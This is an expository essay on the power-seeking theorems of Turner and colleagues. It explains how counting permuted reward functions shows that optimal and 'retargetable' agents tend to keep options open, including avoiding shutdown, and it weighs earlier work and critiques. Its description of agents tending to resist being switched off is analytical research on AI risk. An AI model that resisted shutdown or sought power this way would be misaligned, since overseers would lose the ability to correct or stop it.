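# The permutation-counting argument in power-seeking theorems and its precedents

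## What the theorems claim and what would count as a precedent

The power-seeking theorems are a small family of mathematical results about the choices of agents that pursue goals. The central one comes from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; usually cited in its 2021 version). The paper proves that, in simplified model environments with a particular kind of symmetry, keeping its options open is best for an agent under most of the goals it could have. Where someone can switch the agent off, that usually means staying on.

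The theorems depend heavily on how Turner and colleagues define "most". They take any one goal, list every way of reassigning its rewards, and count how many of the resulting goals favour each choice, without putting probabilities on goals. How much of this was new depends on what counts as a precedent, which in turn depends on what the theorems were meant to make precise.

### Instrumental convergence

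The informal idea behind the theorems is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means. Omohundro (2008) introduced it with a chess-playing robot that resists being turned off. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) explains that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so letting someone switch it off is a very bad action by the robot's own standard. This reasoning does not involve a fear of death. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew easily understood this logic and could explain it to friends.

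The step from chess to goals in general is harder. In the talk, Omohundro argued that more space, time, energy and matter would help with "almost all goals". Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its name and standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. He wrote that some intermediate aims raise the chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He argued that even an artificial agent that cared only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, or about calculating the digits of pi, would have reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

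Neither author attached a measure to "almost all" or "a wide range", and it is not obvious how one would. Simply counting goals does not work, because there are infinitely many on each side. Gallow proved in *Instrumental Divergence* that, for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many sets of desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. An agent might care more about the consequences of either act, and with any of infinitely many strengths.

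One response, which Gallow adopted, is to put a probability distribution over goals and ask how likely a randomly drawn goal is to favour each act. But the answer can depend on the distribution. Turner and colleagues illustrated this with a small environment in which an agent chooses between a room on the left and a room on the right. Going left is optimal with probability 1 if all the probability is on a goal that rewards only the entrance of the left-hand room, and with probability 0 if it is all on a goal that rewards only the entrance of the right-hand room. Nobody's actual beliefs about future AI systems are that lopsided, but people do disagree about which goals such systems are likely to have, and a result that assumes one distribution will not persuade someone who holds another.

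### Permutations and orbits in one small example

The formal setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that acts over time. An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after a given action in a given state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its score is the sum of the rewards of the states it visits from the starting state, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a low γ makes the agent impatient. An optimal policy is one that no other policy outscores. Turner and colleagues described the environment without a reward function so that they could combine the same environment with every possible goal.

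The simplest illustration comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which extends the theorem to agents that need not be optimal. Pac-Man stands at a fork. If he goes left, a ghost kills him and the game ends. If he goes right, he survives and can finish the game at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose these are the only three endings and only the ending matters to his score. His option set then has one member if he goes left (the ghost) and two if he goes right (the cherry and the apple).

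Now take a goal that favours dying: 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry, 0 for the apple. A permutation changes which ending receives which number. Three numbers can go to three endings in six ways:

| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

These six reward functions form the orbit of the original one. Two of them favour left and four favour right.

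A weaker version of this result can be proved without filling in the table. Swapping the ghost's number with the cherry's turns each goal that favours left into one that favours right, because the highest number moves to the cherry, and it never turns two different goals into the same one. So the orbit contains at least as many goals that favour right as goals that favour left. Swapping the ghost's number with the apple's turns the same left-favouring goals into a second, separate set of right-favouring goals, which explains the ratio of two to one. No permutation can turn all four right-favouring goals into different left-favouring ones, because there are only two of those. A swap of this kind, which restores the original when applied twice, is an involution.

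Any three different numbers give the same split as 10, 5 and 0. Repeated numbers make the orbit smaller. For example, 10, 10 and 0 have only three distinct arrangements, of which one favours right and the other two leave Pac-Man indifferent. Each goal belongs to exactly one orbit, and with n states an orbit has at most n! members. One compares the goals that favour left with those that favour right only within each orbit, so the problem of comparing infinite sets does not arise.

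"Most" then has an exact meaning. Most reward functions favour right over left when, for every reward function R,

(number of members of R's orbit that strictly favour right) ≥ (number that strictly favour left).

Turner and colleagues wrote the definition for probability distributions over reward functions, which one can permute in the same way, and a single known reward function is a special case. They compared the orbit to an electorate in which each member casts a vote. The definition is weaker than everyday English because a tied vote satisfies it, but stronger because the inequality has to hold in every orbit and not merely on average, so no starting goal has an orbit in which left wins. They proved, roughly, that left never gets more votes than right when right's option set contains a relabelled copy of left's, provided the environment meets some further conditions.

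### Conclusion, quantifier and method

Three parts of this result could be new, and they can come apart.

The conclusion is that options are worth keeping. It can apply to a single agent with a single goal, such as the chess robot, or to an investor who delays a decision until they know more.

The quantifier is the claim that something holds for many goals at once. Omohundro and Bostrom made such a claim in words before anyone had proved a theorem. Gallow made one mathematically, using randomly chosen desires, and found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open later but no bias towards acquiring resources.

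The method is to count permuted goals. Someone could count permutations for a purpose unrelated to options or agents, and so use the method without reaching the theorems' conclusion.

Turner and colleagues were fairly careful about which of these they claimed. They described their work as the first formal theory of the statistical tendencies of optimal policies, but wrote that they were not the first to study convergence. They pointed to turnpike theory in economics, which studies why certain paths of accumulation tend to be optimal, and to convergent evolution, in which features such as flight arise independently. Both are examples of many different starting points leading to similar results, but they leave open whether anyone had reached such a result by permuting goals.

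A reader might answer the question of novelty in three ways. The most dismissive is that the theorems restate the value of having options, which economists understood long ago. Gallow made a related complaint about the wider literature: some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful, in the same way that it is useful to have birthday candles that cost nothing. Turner and colleagues denied that their own result is a tautology and gave a counterexample. They measure a state's power by the best reward obtainable from there on, averaged over many goals. In one small environment, with rewards drawn independently and uniformly, the action that leads to more power (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Seeking power in their sense therefore differs from choosing optimally, and it takes a proof to connect the two. This answers the charge of tautology, but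 the result could still be an old one.

Another answer is that the conclusion is old and the counting is the contribution, because it gives "most goals" a definite meaning without requiring agreement on a distribution over goals.

The remaining answer is that the counting is new, but we probably can't learn much from it about real agents. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) considers an agent that values being shut down at 3 and every other state at 2 or less. That agent will shut itself down. It would stay on under many permutations of its values, but it acts on the values it has, and Thorstad calls the facts about the permuted versions "motivationally inert". Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They noted that designers try to specify good reward functions, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results do not prove that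 a superintelligent AI would seek power.

### Four features of a precedent

An earlier work might resemble the theorems in one respect but not in others. For example, a work that reaches the same conclusion by other means anticipates the claim but not the proof. The criteria for a precedent therefore need to be specific enough that a candidate can fail them, and we can use four features of the 2021 argument.

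1. It varies the goal and holds the situation fixed. The Pac-Man example keeps the maze and the ghosts and lets the scoring change. Many arguments for flexibility work the other way round: the agent knows what it wants and is unsure what the world will bring. Gallow's has this feature, for a practical reason. He knew of a natural way to spread probability over desires and of no natural way to spread it over all the decisions an agent might face.

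2. It assumes no probability distribution over goals. Gallow's argument lacks this feature. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is a closer case. He requires his results to hold for every distribution that meets three conditions, the main one being that all permuted versions of a goal are equally likely (an exchangeable prior), and he credits Turner and colleagues with an earlier use of permutation invariance. Anyone with an exchangeable prior can turn the count into a probability: if Pac-Man's three rewards are sure to differ, he goes right with probability 2/3. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that counting gives each member of an orbit one equal vote, although people may be likelier to specify some members than others. The inequality holds regardless, but a forecast about an actual agent would need those likelihoods.

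3. It pairs each goal that favours the smaller option set with a permuted goal that favours the larger. This is the step that does the work in the proof. Finding an optimal policy for even one reward function can be difficult, and there are uncountably many reward functions. The pairing avoids that labour, because one needs to know only that the permutation reverses the preference, whatever the optimal policies turn out to be. A work that computes averages over goals, or that shows by some other route that larger sets do better, does not have this feature.

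4. It concludes which way agents tend to choose. This is more than the claim that options are useful to have. Gallow points out that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, and that he is still not at all likely to try to become one, given the time it would take and the chance of failure. Thorstad draws the same line through Bostrom's thesis, which moves from what would help an agent reach its goal to what the agent is likely to pursue. In the Pac-Man example the count is of goals for which going right is the better choice, all things considered, so it bears directly on what an optimal agent does. An argument could also permute goals and find that every choice comes out even, and it would then share the method and lack this feature.

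## The 2021 theorem: counting permuted reward functions

The four-to-two count in the Pac-Man example assumes that only the ending affects the score and that Pac-Man can choose his ending with certainty. Turner and colleagues wanted an argument that also covers corridors, loops, chance and impatient agents, so they described each policy as a list of numbers, one for each state, and permuted the lists.

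### Policies as vectors

Suppose we turn the fork into a complete MDP with five states. Pac-Man starts at the fork. If he goes left, he meets the ghost and stays there for good. If he goes right, he reaches a junction, then moves to either the cherry or the apple and stays there for good.

A policy's visit distribution records how much time the policy spends in each state, with a visit at step t counting as γ^t. At γ = 1/2 there are three of them:

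| Policy | Fork | Ghost | Junction | Cherry | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then cherry | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Right, then apple | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

A policy's score is the sum of each entry in its vector multiplied by that state's reward. This well-known formula makes the problem much easier to handle, because each action corresponds to a finite set of vectors (its option set), and the best score available after that action is the highest score of any vector in that set.

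A set B "contains a copy" of a set A if some involution of the states turns every vector in A into a vector in B. In the table, going right does not contain a copy of going left, because the vector for going left has two non-zero entries and the others each have three. If there were also a corridor on the left, before the ghost, then going right would contain a copy, because we could swap the two corridors and swap the ghost with the cherry.

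The missing corridor matters at γ = 1/2, where left is better if the ghost's reward is higher than the average of the junction's reward and the larger of the cherry's and the apple's. The rewards 15, 14, 12, 8 and 0 can be assigned to the five states in 120 ways. Left is better in 70 of them and right in 50, so dying is optimal for most goals in this orbit. This is because the one step at the junction, which Pac-Man can't avoid if he goes right, counts as much as all the later steps together. If he cares only about the long run, right is better in 80 of the 120 assignments and left in 40.

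### Voting by beliefs

The formal definition of "most" applies to probability distributions over reward functions, which we can think of as beliefs about the agent's goal. Permuting a distribution means rearranging which state gets which reward, in the same way for every reward function it covers. The orbit of a distribution D is the set of all distributions that permuting D can produce.

For example, suppose someone is 80% sure that Pac-Man wants only the ghost and 20% sure that he wants only the cherry. Left is then optimal with probability 0.8. There are six ways to assign the 80% and the 20% to two of the three endings. Left is more likely to be optimal in the two where the ghost has the 80%, and right is in the other four.

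In general, let f₁(D) and f₂(D) be any two numbers that depend on the distribution, such as the probabilities that two actions are optimal. In the final text (definition 6.5), f₁ is at least f₂ for most distributions in a class when, for every D in the class,

(number of D′ in D's orbit with f₁(D′) > f₂(D′)) ≥ (number with f₁(D′) < f₂(D′)).

When the reward function is known, each direction is optimal with probability 0 or 1. In a tie, such as when the ghost and the cherry each give a reward of 10 and the apple gives 0, both directions are optimal with probability 1, so the reward function isn't counted for either.

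These majorities do not combine like ordinary inequalities. Even if most distributions rank state B above state A, and most rank C above B, most may not rank C above B above A. Turner and colleagues point out that the two majorities may consist of different members of the orbit.

### Why the larger set cannot lose

The proof uses sets of vectors. Let A be the smaller set, and let B be a set that contains a copy of A under the involution φ. For a reward vector r, let A(r) and B(r) be the best scores available in A and B.

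If we relabel the states in both the vectors and the rewards, every score stays the same. The relabelled version of A is a part of B, and the best score in a part of B cannot be higher than the best score in all of B. Therefore, for every r,

A(r) ≤ B(φr).

This also holds if we start from φr instead of r. Applying φ twice changes nothing, so

A(φr) ≤ B(r).

Now suppose that r favours the smaller set, so that B(r) < A(r). Putting the three inequalities together gives

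A(φr) ≤ B(r) < A(r) ≤ B(φr),

and so φr favours the larger set. In the Pac-Man table, with 10 for the ghost, 5 for the cherry, 0 for the apple and a swap of ghost and cherry, the chain reads 5 ≤ 5 < 10 ≤ 10.

φ gives different reward functions different partners, because applying φ again recovers the original. Within each orbit, every reward function that favours A therefore has its own partner that favours B, so at least as many reward functions favour B as favour A. The same steps work for distributions, with the scores replaced by their averages.

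The argument needs an involution, and other permutations can fail. Suppose A consists of staying in state 1 and B of staying in state 2, and the permutation sends state 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. If the three states have rewards of 2, 1 and 3, state 1 has a higher reward than state 2. After the permutation the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, so state 1 still has a higher reward than state 2.

A single involution shows only that B gets at least as many votes as A. Turner and colleagues prove more when B has a non-dominated option outside the copy, meaning an option that some reward function makes strictly better than every alternative. In that case, the reverse claim, that A does at least as well as B for most distributions, is false. B still does not have a strict majority in every orbit, because a reward function that assigns the same reward to every state always produces a 0 to 0 tie. Turner and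 colleagues ask whether a million suitable involutions would produce a larger majority than one, but leave the question for later work.

### POWER

The word "power" in the paper's title has a technical meaning, which the authors write in capitals. Let V*(s, γ) be the best score obtainable from state s, and R(s) the reward of s itself. Then

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

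where the average runs over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor in front keeps the measure finite, since total scores usually grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The ghost state then has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. Turner and colleagues also describe a state where the agent can either stay or visit a neighbouring state, from which it must come straight back. The agent can choose only on every other step, and if it is very patient, the POWER of that state is about 7/12.

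POWER depends on the distribution. If we are certain that only the ghost state carries a reward, then the ghost state has the most POWER. States are therefore also compared by counting the permutations of a distribution that favor each one. By Proposition 6.6, if the options at state s contain a copy of the non-dominated options at state s′, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most bounded distributions, at every discount rate from 0 to 1. The distributions need to be bounded only so that the average exists.

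The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy, and the authors give an example where this assumption seems wrong. At one state, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. At a second state, two actions each lead to a different special outcome, and the astronomically many others all lead to a third. The second state has more POWER because it offers three outcomes. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two special ones, so in practice the first state gives it more control. The authors sketch a version of POWER that uses the policies the agent knows about.

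### Conditions for a choice between actions

Proposition 6.9 covers a choice between two actions, a and a′, at a state s. It assumes that the options after a contain a copy of the options after a′. It then draws two conclusions, each with its own further condition, and both hold at every discount rate:

- If the agent cannot get back to s after taking a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER on average for most bounded distributions.
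- If the only way to reach the states that lie beyond a or a′ is to take one of those two actions at s (or an action with identical effects), then a is at least as likely as a′ to be optimal for most distributions.

The condition that the agent cannot return to s after taking a′ is needed because "the options after a′" include only policies that take a′ whenever they are at s. Suppose a′ leads to a waiting room with a door back to s. An agent in the waiting room can return and take a, so the room has at least some of the POWER that comes from a's options, which a count of the options after a′ would leave out.

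The other condition concerns the alternatives to both actions, because an optimal action must be at least as good as everything else available, not only its rival. Suppose a machine has four buttons. One gives a fair coin flip between prizes w and x, another gives a fair coin flip between y and z, and the last two give y and z outright. The two flips are copies of each other, but they aren't optimal equally often. If y and z have different rewards, taking the better one outright is always better than flipping between them. If we assign rewards of 5, 2, 1 and 0 to the four prizes in all 24 ways, the flip between w and x is optimal in 12 cases and the flip between y and z in none.

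The pairing fails here because the swap also changes the other buttons. Exchanging w with y and x with z turns "y for certain" into "w for certain", which no button offers. If the prizes y and z could be reached only through the coin flip, the swap would leave every other option unchanged and the proof would hold.

Proposition 6.9 requires the options to match step by step, and Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy. In the five-state maze, one extra corridor broke the match. As an application, they suggest a robot moving through a room with a vase. Breaking the vase reduces the robot's options, so optimal policies should tend not to break it. This concerns only the robot's immediate choice, and the options it keeps by leaving the vase intact include breaking it later.

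### Agents that care about the long run

The main theorem depends only on where the agent ends up, so it doesn't need the step-by-step matching. A recurrent state distribution (RSD) gives the share of time that a policy spends in each state in the long run. It is the limit of (1 − γ) times the visit distribution as γ approaches 1. The fork and the junction have a long-run share of zero, so the maze has three RSDs: always at the ghost, always at the cherry and always at the apple. An average-optimal policy earns the highest average reward per step in the long run.

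Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of RSDs that are reachable from the same state, D and D′. It has two conditions:

- D contains a copy of D′.
- No other non-dominated RSD spends time in any state that appears in D or D′.

Then, for most distributions over reward functions, an average-optimal policy is at least as likely to end up in D as in D′. If D also has a non-dominated RSD outside the copy, the reverse claim is false. The second condition serves the same purpose as proposition 6.9's condition on alternative actions. In the four-button machine, "y for certain" shares a state with the flip between y and z, so the theorem does not apply.

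Corollary 6.14 is the result relevant to shutdown. Suppose the agent can reach at least two different states with certainty and stay in each of them forever. Then, for most distributions, average-optimal policies are at least as likely to end up somewhere else as to stay in any given one of those states. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim is false. The proof swaps the given state with one of the others. The two sets being compared now include every RSD, so no other RSDs remain that could overlap with them.

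The corollary applies only to where an agent stays, not to where it passes through. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Optimal robots tend not to idle on that spot, but they may well walk across it. A robot cannot leave shutdown, however, so if it tends not to stay shut down, it must tend not to enter that state. Turner and colleagues make the same point about the real Pac-Man game, in which the player can die at once by going left or reach thousands of other RSDs by going elsewhere.

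The corollary requires that a policy can guarantee a particular later ending. If the ghosts move at random and the "game over" screen records where everything was at the end, no policy can do this, and the corollary does not apply. Randomness can change the result because two endings that Pac-Man cannot choose between do not count as two options. Suppose going left leads to the ghost for certain, while going right leads to a fair coin flip between the cherry and the apple. If the endings carry rewards of 10, 0 and 0, right is better in two of the three ways to assign them. If the rewards are 10, 10 and 0, left is better in two of the three, because a certain 10 is better than an even chance of 10 or 0. Neither direction is therefore favoured for "most" goals.

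If the advantage is strict at γ = 1 for a given distribution, it is also strict for discount rates close enough to 1. How close depends on the case, and the count of 70 to 50 in favour of dying shows that γ = 1/2 can be too far away. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" says that randomly generated environments are unlikely to meet its conditions, but argues that the structured environments researchers commonly use meet them easily, particularly when the agent can die or be switched off. This is plausible for deterministic games, but it is an unproven judgement about which environments matter.

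### Why more POWER is not always optimal

The theorem about the long run does not cover which action an agent should take first, and an action can lead to more POWER without being more likely to be optimal. In the counterexample mentioned earlier, the action leading to more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3. A simple environment with the same numbers shows how this result, which can look paradoxical, happens.

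An agent can go north to a hall or north-east to a lobby. From the hall, it can stay forever or continue to the lobby. From the lobby, it must go to one of two rooms and remain there. The hall therefore leads to three places to stay, and the lobby leads to two. With independent uniform rewards and a very patient agent, the hall's POWER is 3/4 and the lobby's is 2/3.

Going north is worthwhile only if the hall is the best of the three places, which has a probability of 1/3. Otherwise one of the two rooms is best, and going through the hall uses a step that the agent could have spent there. The hall is therefore a detour for most goals, even though everything available from the lobby is also available from the hall.

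This example is consistent with proposition 6.9, because going north does not contain a copy of going north-east. Every route from the hall to the rooms is one step longer. The example means that "tends to seek POWER" and "tends to be optimal" need separate proofs. The proposition establishes both, under slightly different conditions.

### From one distribution to every orbit

Up to the sixth version of the paper, the main results assumed that every state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution. Under that assumption, keeping more options open is more likely to be optimal. The June 2021 version introduced orbits and the count within each one. Earlier proofs had already used the permutation to match the smaller set of options with part of the larger one, and the new version also applied it to the reward functions.

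The old assumption, that all states have independent rewards from the same distribution, is a special case of the new definition. Permuting the states then leaves the reward distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member, and counting over the orbit reduces to comparing two probabilities. The same lemma therefore gives the earlier kind of result.

The change made the result more general. Few people believe that the rewards of different states are independent and identically distributed. Designers aim for particular outcomes, and similar states usually have similar rewards. The orbit version applies to any belief that accounts for these patterns, and even to a single known reward function. The June 2021 text defined "most" only for bounded distributions. The final text is slightly more general because it lets the class of distributions vary, so the results about optimality hold for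 every distribution and only those about POWER need the bound.

The drawback is that the conclusion is weaker for any particular belief. Someone who accepted the old assumption could conclude that a given agent would probably keep its options open. Someone with a different belief learns only that this conclusion holds, counting ties, for at least half of the rearranged versions of that belief. Their own belief may be one of the exceptions, and the count weights every member of its orbit equally.

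### Relatives that the authors named

The paper mentions three earlier studies of convergence that are fairly distant from its own work: turnpike theory, convergent evolution, and the finding that computer vision networks reliably learn to detect edges. It also cites more closely related work on reinforcement learning.

Some earlier work concerns value functions, which give the best score obtainable from each state under a given goal. According to Turner and colleagues, Schaul and colleagues (2015) trained a system to learn regularities across the value functions of many goals, which suggests that some states are valuable for many of them. Like the theorems, this work varies the goal and keeps the environment fixed, but it learns the regularities and doesn't prove which direction they must take. Menache and colleagues (2002) designed agents that identify and head for "bottleneck" states,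 which are useful for many objectives.

The paper also cites Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, as an example of researchers who expect advanced agents to acquire resources. That earlier work had already treated instrumental goals formally. The later paper's claim to be first covers only the statistical tendencies of optimal policies, meaning what such policies do across many goals.

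The closest precedent in the reference list is probably Regan and Boutilier (2010), who studied MDPs with uncertain rewards. They called a policy non-dominated if it is optimal for some reward function in a given set. Turner and colleagues adopted a stronger version that requires the policy to be strictly better than every alternative. This definition applies to a whole set of goals and needs no probabilities, but it covers only whether any goal favours a policy, not how many do. Turner and colleagues name no earlier work that counts goals by pairing each one with a permuted one.

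## The 2022 extension to retargetable decision-makers

The 2021 theorem is about optimal policies, which trained systems rarely learn. Turner and Tadepalli showed that the argument from counting permuted goals works for any decision procedure whose choice moves from one set of outcomes to another when its goal is permuted. They called such procedures retargetable. These procedures need not be optimal, and they include some that learn by trial and error and some that try to do as badly as possible.

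### Parameters in place of goals

The new theorem uses a parameter θ that controls the decision procedure, and it doesn't involve states, transitions or discount rates. The parameter could be a reward function or the position of a dial. The set of parameters under consideration is Θ. For two sets of outcomes A and B, f(A | θ) is usually the probability that the procedure picks an outcome in A when its parameter is θ. A parameter θ favours B over A if f(B | θ) > f(A | θ).

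"Most" now comes in strengths. By definition 3.2, the procedure chooses B over A for most parameters with strength n if, for every θ in Θ,

(number of members of θ's orbit that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

The 2021 definition is the case n = 1. If the inequality holds with strength n, at least n/(n + 1) of every orbit either favours B or is tied.

A procedure is simply retargetable from A to B (definition 3.3) if a single permutation turns every parameter that favours A into one that favours B. Definition 3.5 asks for more. For each orbit there must be n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, such that for every θ in the orbit that favours A:

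1. Each φᵢθ favours B.
2. Each φᵢθ is still in Θ.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even if they start from different members of the orbit that favour A.

Theorem 3.6 says that a procedure meeting these conditions chooses B over A for most parameters with strength n. To prove it, take any orbit and let V_A be the members that favour A and V_B the members that favour B. Apply φ₁ to everything in V_A. A permutation can always be undone, so different parameters stay different, and the result is a set of the same size as V_A. Conditions 1 and 2 place this whole set inside V_B. The same is true of φ₂ and the rest, and condition 3 ensures that the n sets do not overlap. V_B therefore has room for n separate copies of V_A:

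|V_B| ≥ |φ₁V_A| + … + |φₙV_A| = n|V_A|.

These permutations do not have to be involutions, because the conditions already include that permuting a goal reverses the preference. The 2021 proof used an involution to show this reversal.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" answers a question that Turner and colleagues had left for later work, showing that a million suitable permutations guarantee a ratio of at least a million to one. An appendix applies this result to optimal policies in MDPs, where the ratio is at least the number of whole copies of the smaller option set that fit inside the larger one. If an agent can reach two final states by going left and three by going right, only one whole copy fits, so the theorem guarantees only a ratio of at least one to one. With five different rewards, going right is optimal in 72 of the 120 arrangements, a ratio of three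 to two. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that fractional ratios like this hold in general.

### Five actions in Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The game is known to be hard for AI agents because points are rare. The player starts on a platform above a ladder and has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Set A contains only "down", and set B contains the other four.

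Suppose each of the five actions has a different reward and the agent picks the action with the highest one. There are 120 ways to assign the five rewards to the actions. "Down" has the highest reward in 24 of them, because the other four rewards can then go in any order, and another action has it in the remaining 96. The four permutations each swap "down" with one of the other actions. Swapping "down" with "jump" turns the 24 assignments in which "down" has the highest reward into the 24 in which "jump" does, and the other three swaps work the same way. The four resulting sets do not overlap, because only one action can have the highest reward in any assignment, so the ratio of assignments in which the agent picks another action to those in which it picks "down" is four to one.

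The same 120 arrangements give different counts for other procedures:

| Procedure | Favour "down" | Favour the other four | Retargetable from "down"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 24 | 96 | Yes, with n = 4 |
| Learns by trial and error | 24 | 96 | Yes, with n = 4 |
| Picks at random | 0 | 120 | Yes, trivially |
| Always picks "down" | 120 | 0 | No |

The random chooser ignores the rewards and picks one of the four actions other than "down" with probability 4/5. It counts as retargetable only because no arrangement of the rewards makes it favour "down", so the conditions hold vacuously. The procedure that always picks "down" also ignores the rewards, but no permutation of them changes its choice, so it is not retargetable.

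The learner is a simple bandit algorithm, which learns the value of a few actions by trying them. In each of 100 trials, it usually repeats the action that looks best so far, but with probability ε it tries a different one. It then settles on the action with the highest estimated reward. The rewards never vary, so one try is enough to learn an action's value, and the learner ends up with the best action with probability at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰. This bound is 92% for ε = 0.1 but only 22% for ε = 0.01. The proof treats the probability as close to 1, so it relies on a reasonable amount of exploration.

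These counts concern rewards for actions, and the result can be the opposite if the rewards are for outcomes. Suppose every first action except "down" kills the player. An agent that maximises the reward of its first action still picks a fatal one in 96 of the 120 arrangements. But if the rewards are for where the player ends up, most reward functions favour "down", because a living player can reach more places. A claim about what agents "tend to" do is therefore incomplete without a statement of what the permutations rearrange. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful in practice.

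### Leaving the first room

The more interesting question is whether the player leaves the game's first room, which takes a long series of correct moves. Turner and Tadepalli assign a reward to each screen the player could be looking at after 1,000 steps, and consider an agent that reaches the screen with the highest reward. Some of these screens can be reached only by leaving the room. If there are a thousand times as many of these as of the others, then in each orbit, at least a thousand times as many reward functions lead the agent to a screen that requires leaving as to one that doesn't.

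"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" proves this result for screens, then extends it to the act of leaving, because a player might also leave and come back. But the proof takes the number of screens as given. The paper argues that leaving makes combinatorially more screens available, with more rooms, scores and inventories, but does not count them. The assumption seems safe for this game.

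"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" also proves a version with more realistic goals, in which the reward depends only on how many keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end, with one weight for each kind of item. The first room contains only a key. If the player could carry only one item and the weights were positive and all different, the key would have the highest weight in 6 of the 24 arrangements of the weights, and an item outside the room would in the other 18. The proved ratio is likewise at least three to one.

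The results about deep reinforcement learning are semi-formal at best. The paper discusses three cases:

- DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game and so never picked up the first key. Changing the value of the items could not have affected what it learned, and Turner and Tadepalli infer that it is not retargetable away from the first room.
- A hypothetical algorithm can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. It stays in the first room only if the key is worth more than the sword, so swapping their weights makes it leave.
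- Go-Explore, the algorithm that eventually solved the game, is "probably" good enough at exploring to be more retargetable still.

The argument for the hypothetical algorithm has to exclude the goal that gives every item a weight of zero. An agent trained on this goal has nothing to learn from and tends to stay in the room. Permuting the four zeros changes nothing, so this goal is the only one in its orbit. Including it would make the general claim false, because that orbit would have one goal that favors staying and none that favor leaving.

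Based on these cases, "Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power" speculates that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, because an algorithm is useful when people can apply it to many different tasks. If so, training would produce stronger power-seeking tendencies as it improved. This conclusion also depends on whether training with different rewards gives agents different goals.

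### Procedures that look only at expected utility

The most general result about particular kinds of decision-makers is theorem A.13, which covers every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. If we relabel the options and move their utilities with them, the probabilities of choosing them move in the same way. If B contains n copies of A, and the permutations leave the full menu of options unchanged, then the procedure chooses B over A for most utility functions, with strength n. The proof uses the same chain of inequalities as the 2021 proof, but replaces the best score available in a set with the probability of choosing from that set.

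The 2022 extension covers agents that pick the worst option, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and agents that choose better options with higher probability. In the Pac-Man example with utilities of 10, 5 and 0, an agent that wants the lowest utility goes right in four of the six arrangements, the same number as an agent that wants the highest.

The extension also covers satisficers, which choose at random among all options that are good enough. Suppose a satisficer accepts any ending worth at least 3. In two of the six arrangements the ghost is worth 0, and the satisficer always goes right. In the other four, the ghost and one of the fruits are both acceptable, so it goes each way half the time. Two arrangements therefore strictly favour right, none favour left and four are ties. The theorem still holds. Satisficing clearly weakens the tendency in this example but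 does not remove it in the formal sense.

In their section on prior work, Turner and Tadepalli discuss only the 2021 theorem as a forerunner of their mathematics. They cite the literature that defines satisficing and similar rules, but not the economist Gary Becker, who had drawn conclusions that hold for arbitrary decision rules long before.

### How much does retargetability assume?

On a sceptical reading, the theorem has very little content once optimality and MDPs are removed, because its conditions already contain its conclusion. If every parameter that favours A has n partners of its own that favour B, then at least n times as many parameters favour B. One of the paper's own examples supports this reading. A procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and goes left if the number is 1 and right otherwise. It is retargetable because we can swap 1 with any of the other five numbers. The theorem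 implies that at least five times as many numbers lead right as left, but this is already clear from the description of the procedure.

Nor does theorem 3.6 mention options or power. A and B can be any two sets, and B does not have to be the larger one. Consider a machine with three settings, which picks one of three outcomes with these probabilities:

| Setting | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 3/6 | 2/6 |
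| 2 | 2/6 | 1/6 | 3/6 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 2/6 | 1/6 |

X is likelier than Y at two of the three settings, Y is likelier than Z at two, and Z is likelier than X at two. The machine is retargetable with n = 2 from Y to X, from Z to Y and from X to Z, so it "tends" to choose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. This cannot be because each outcome offers more options than the next, since X would then have to offer more options than itself.

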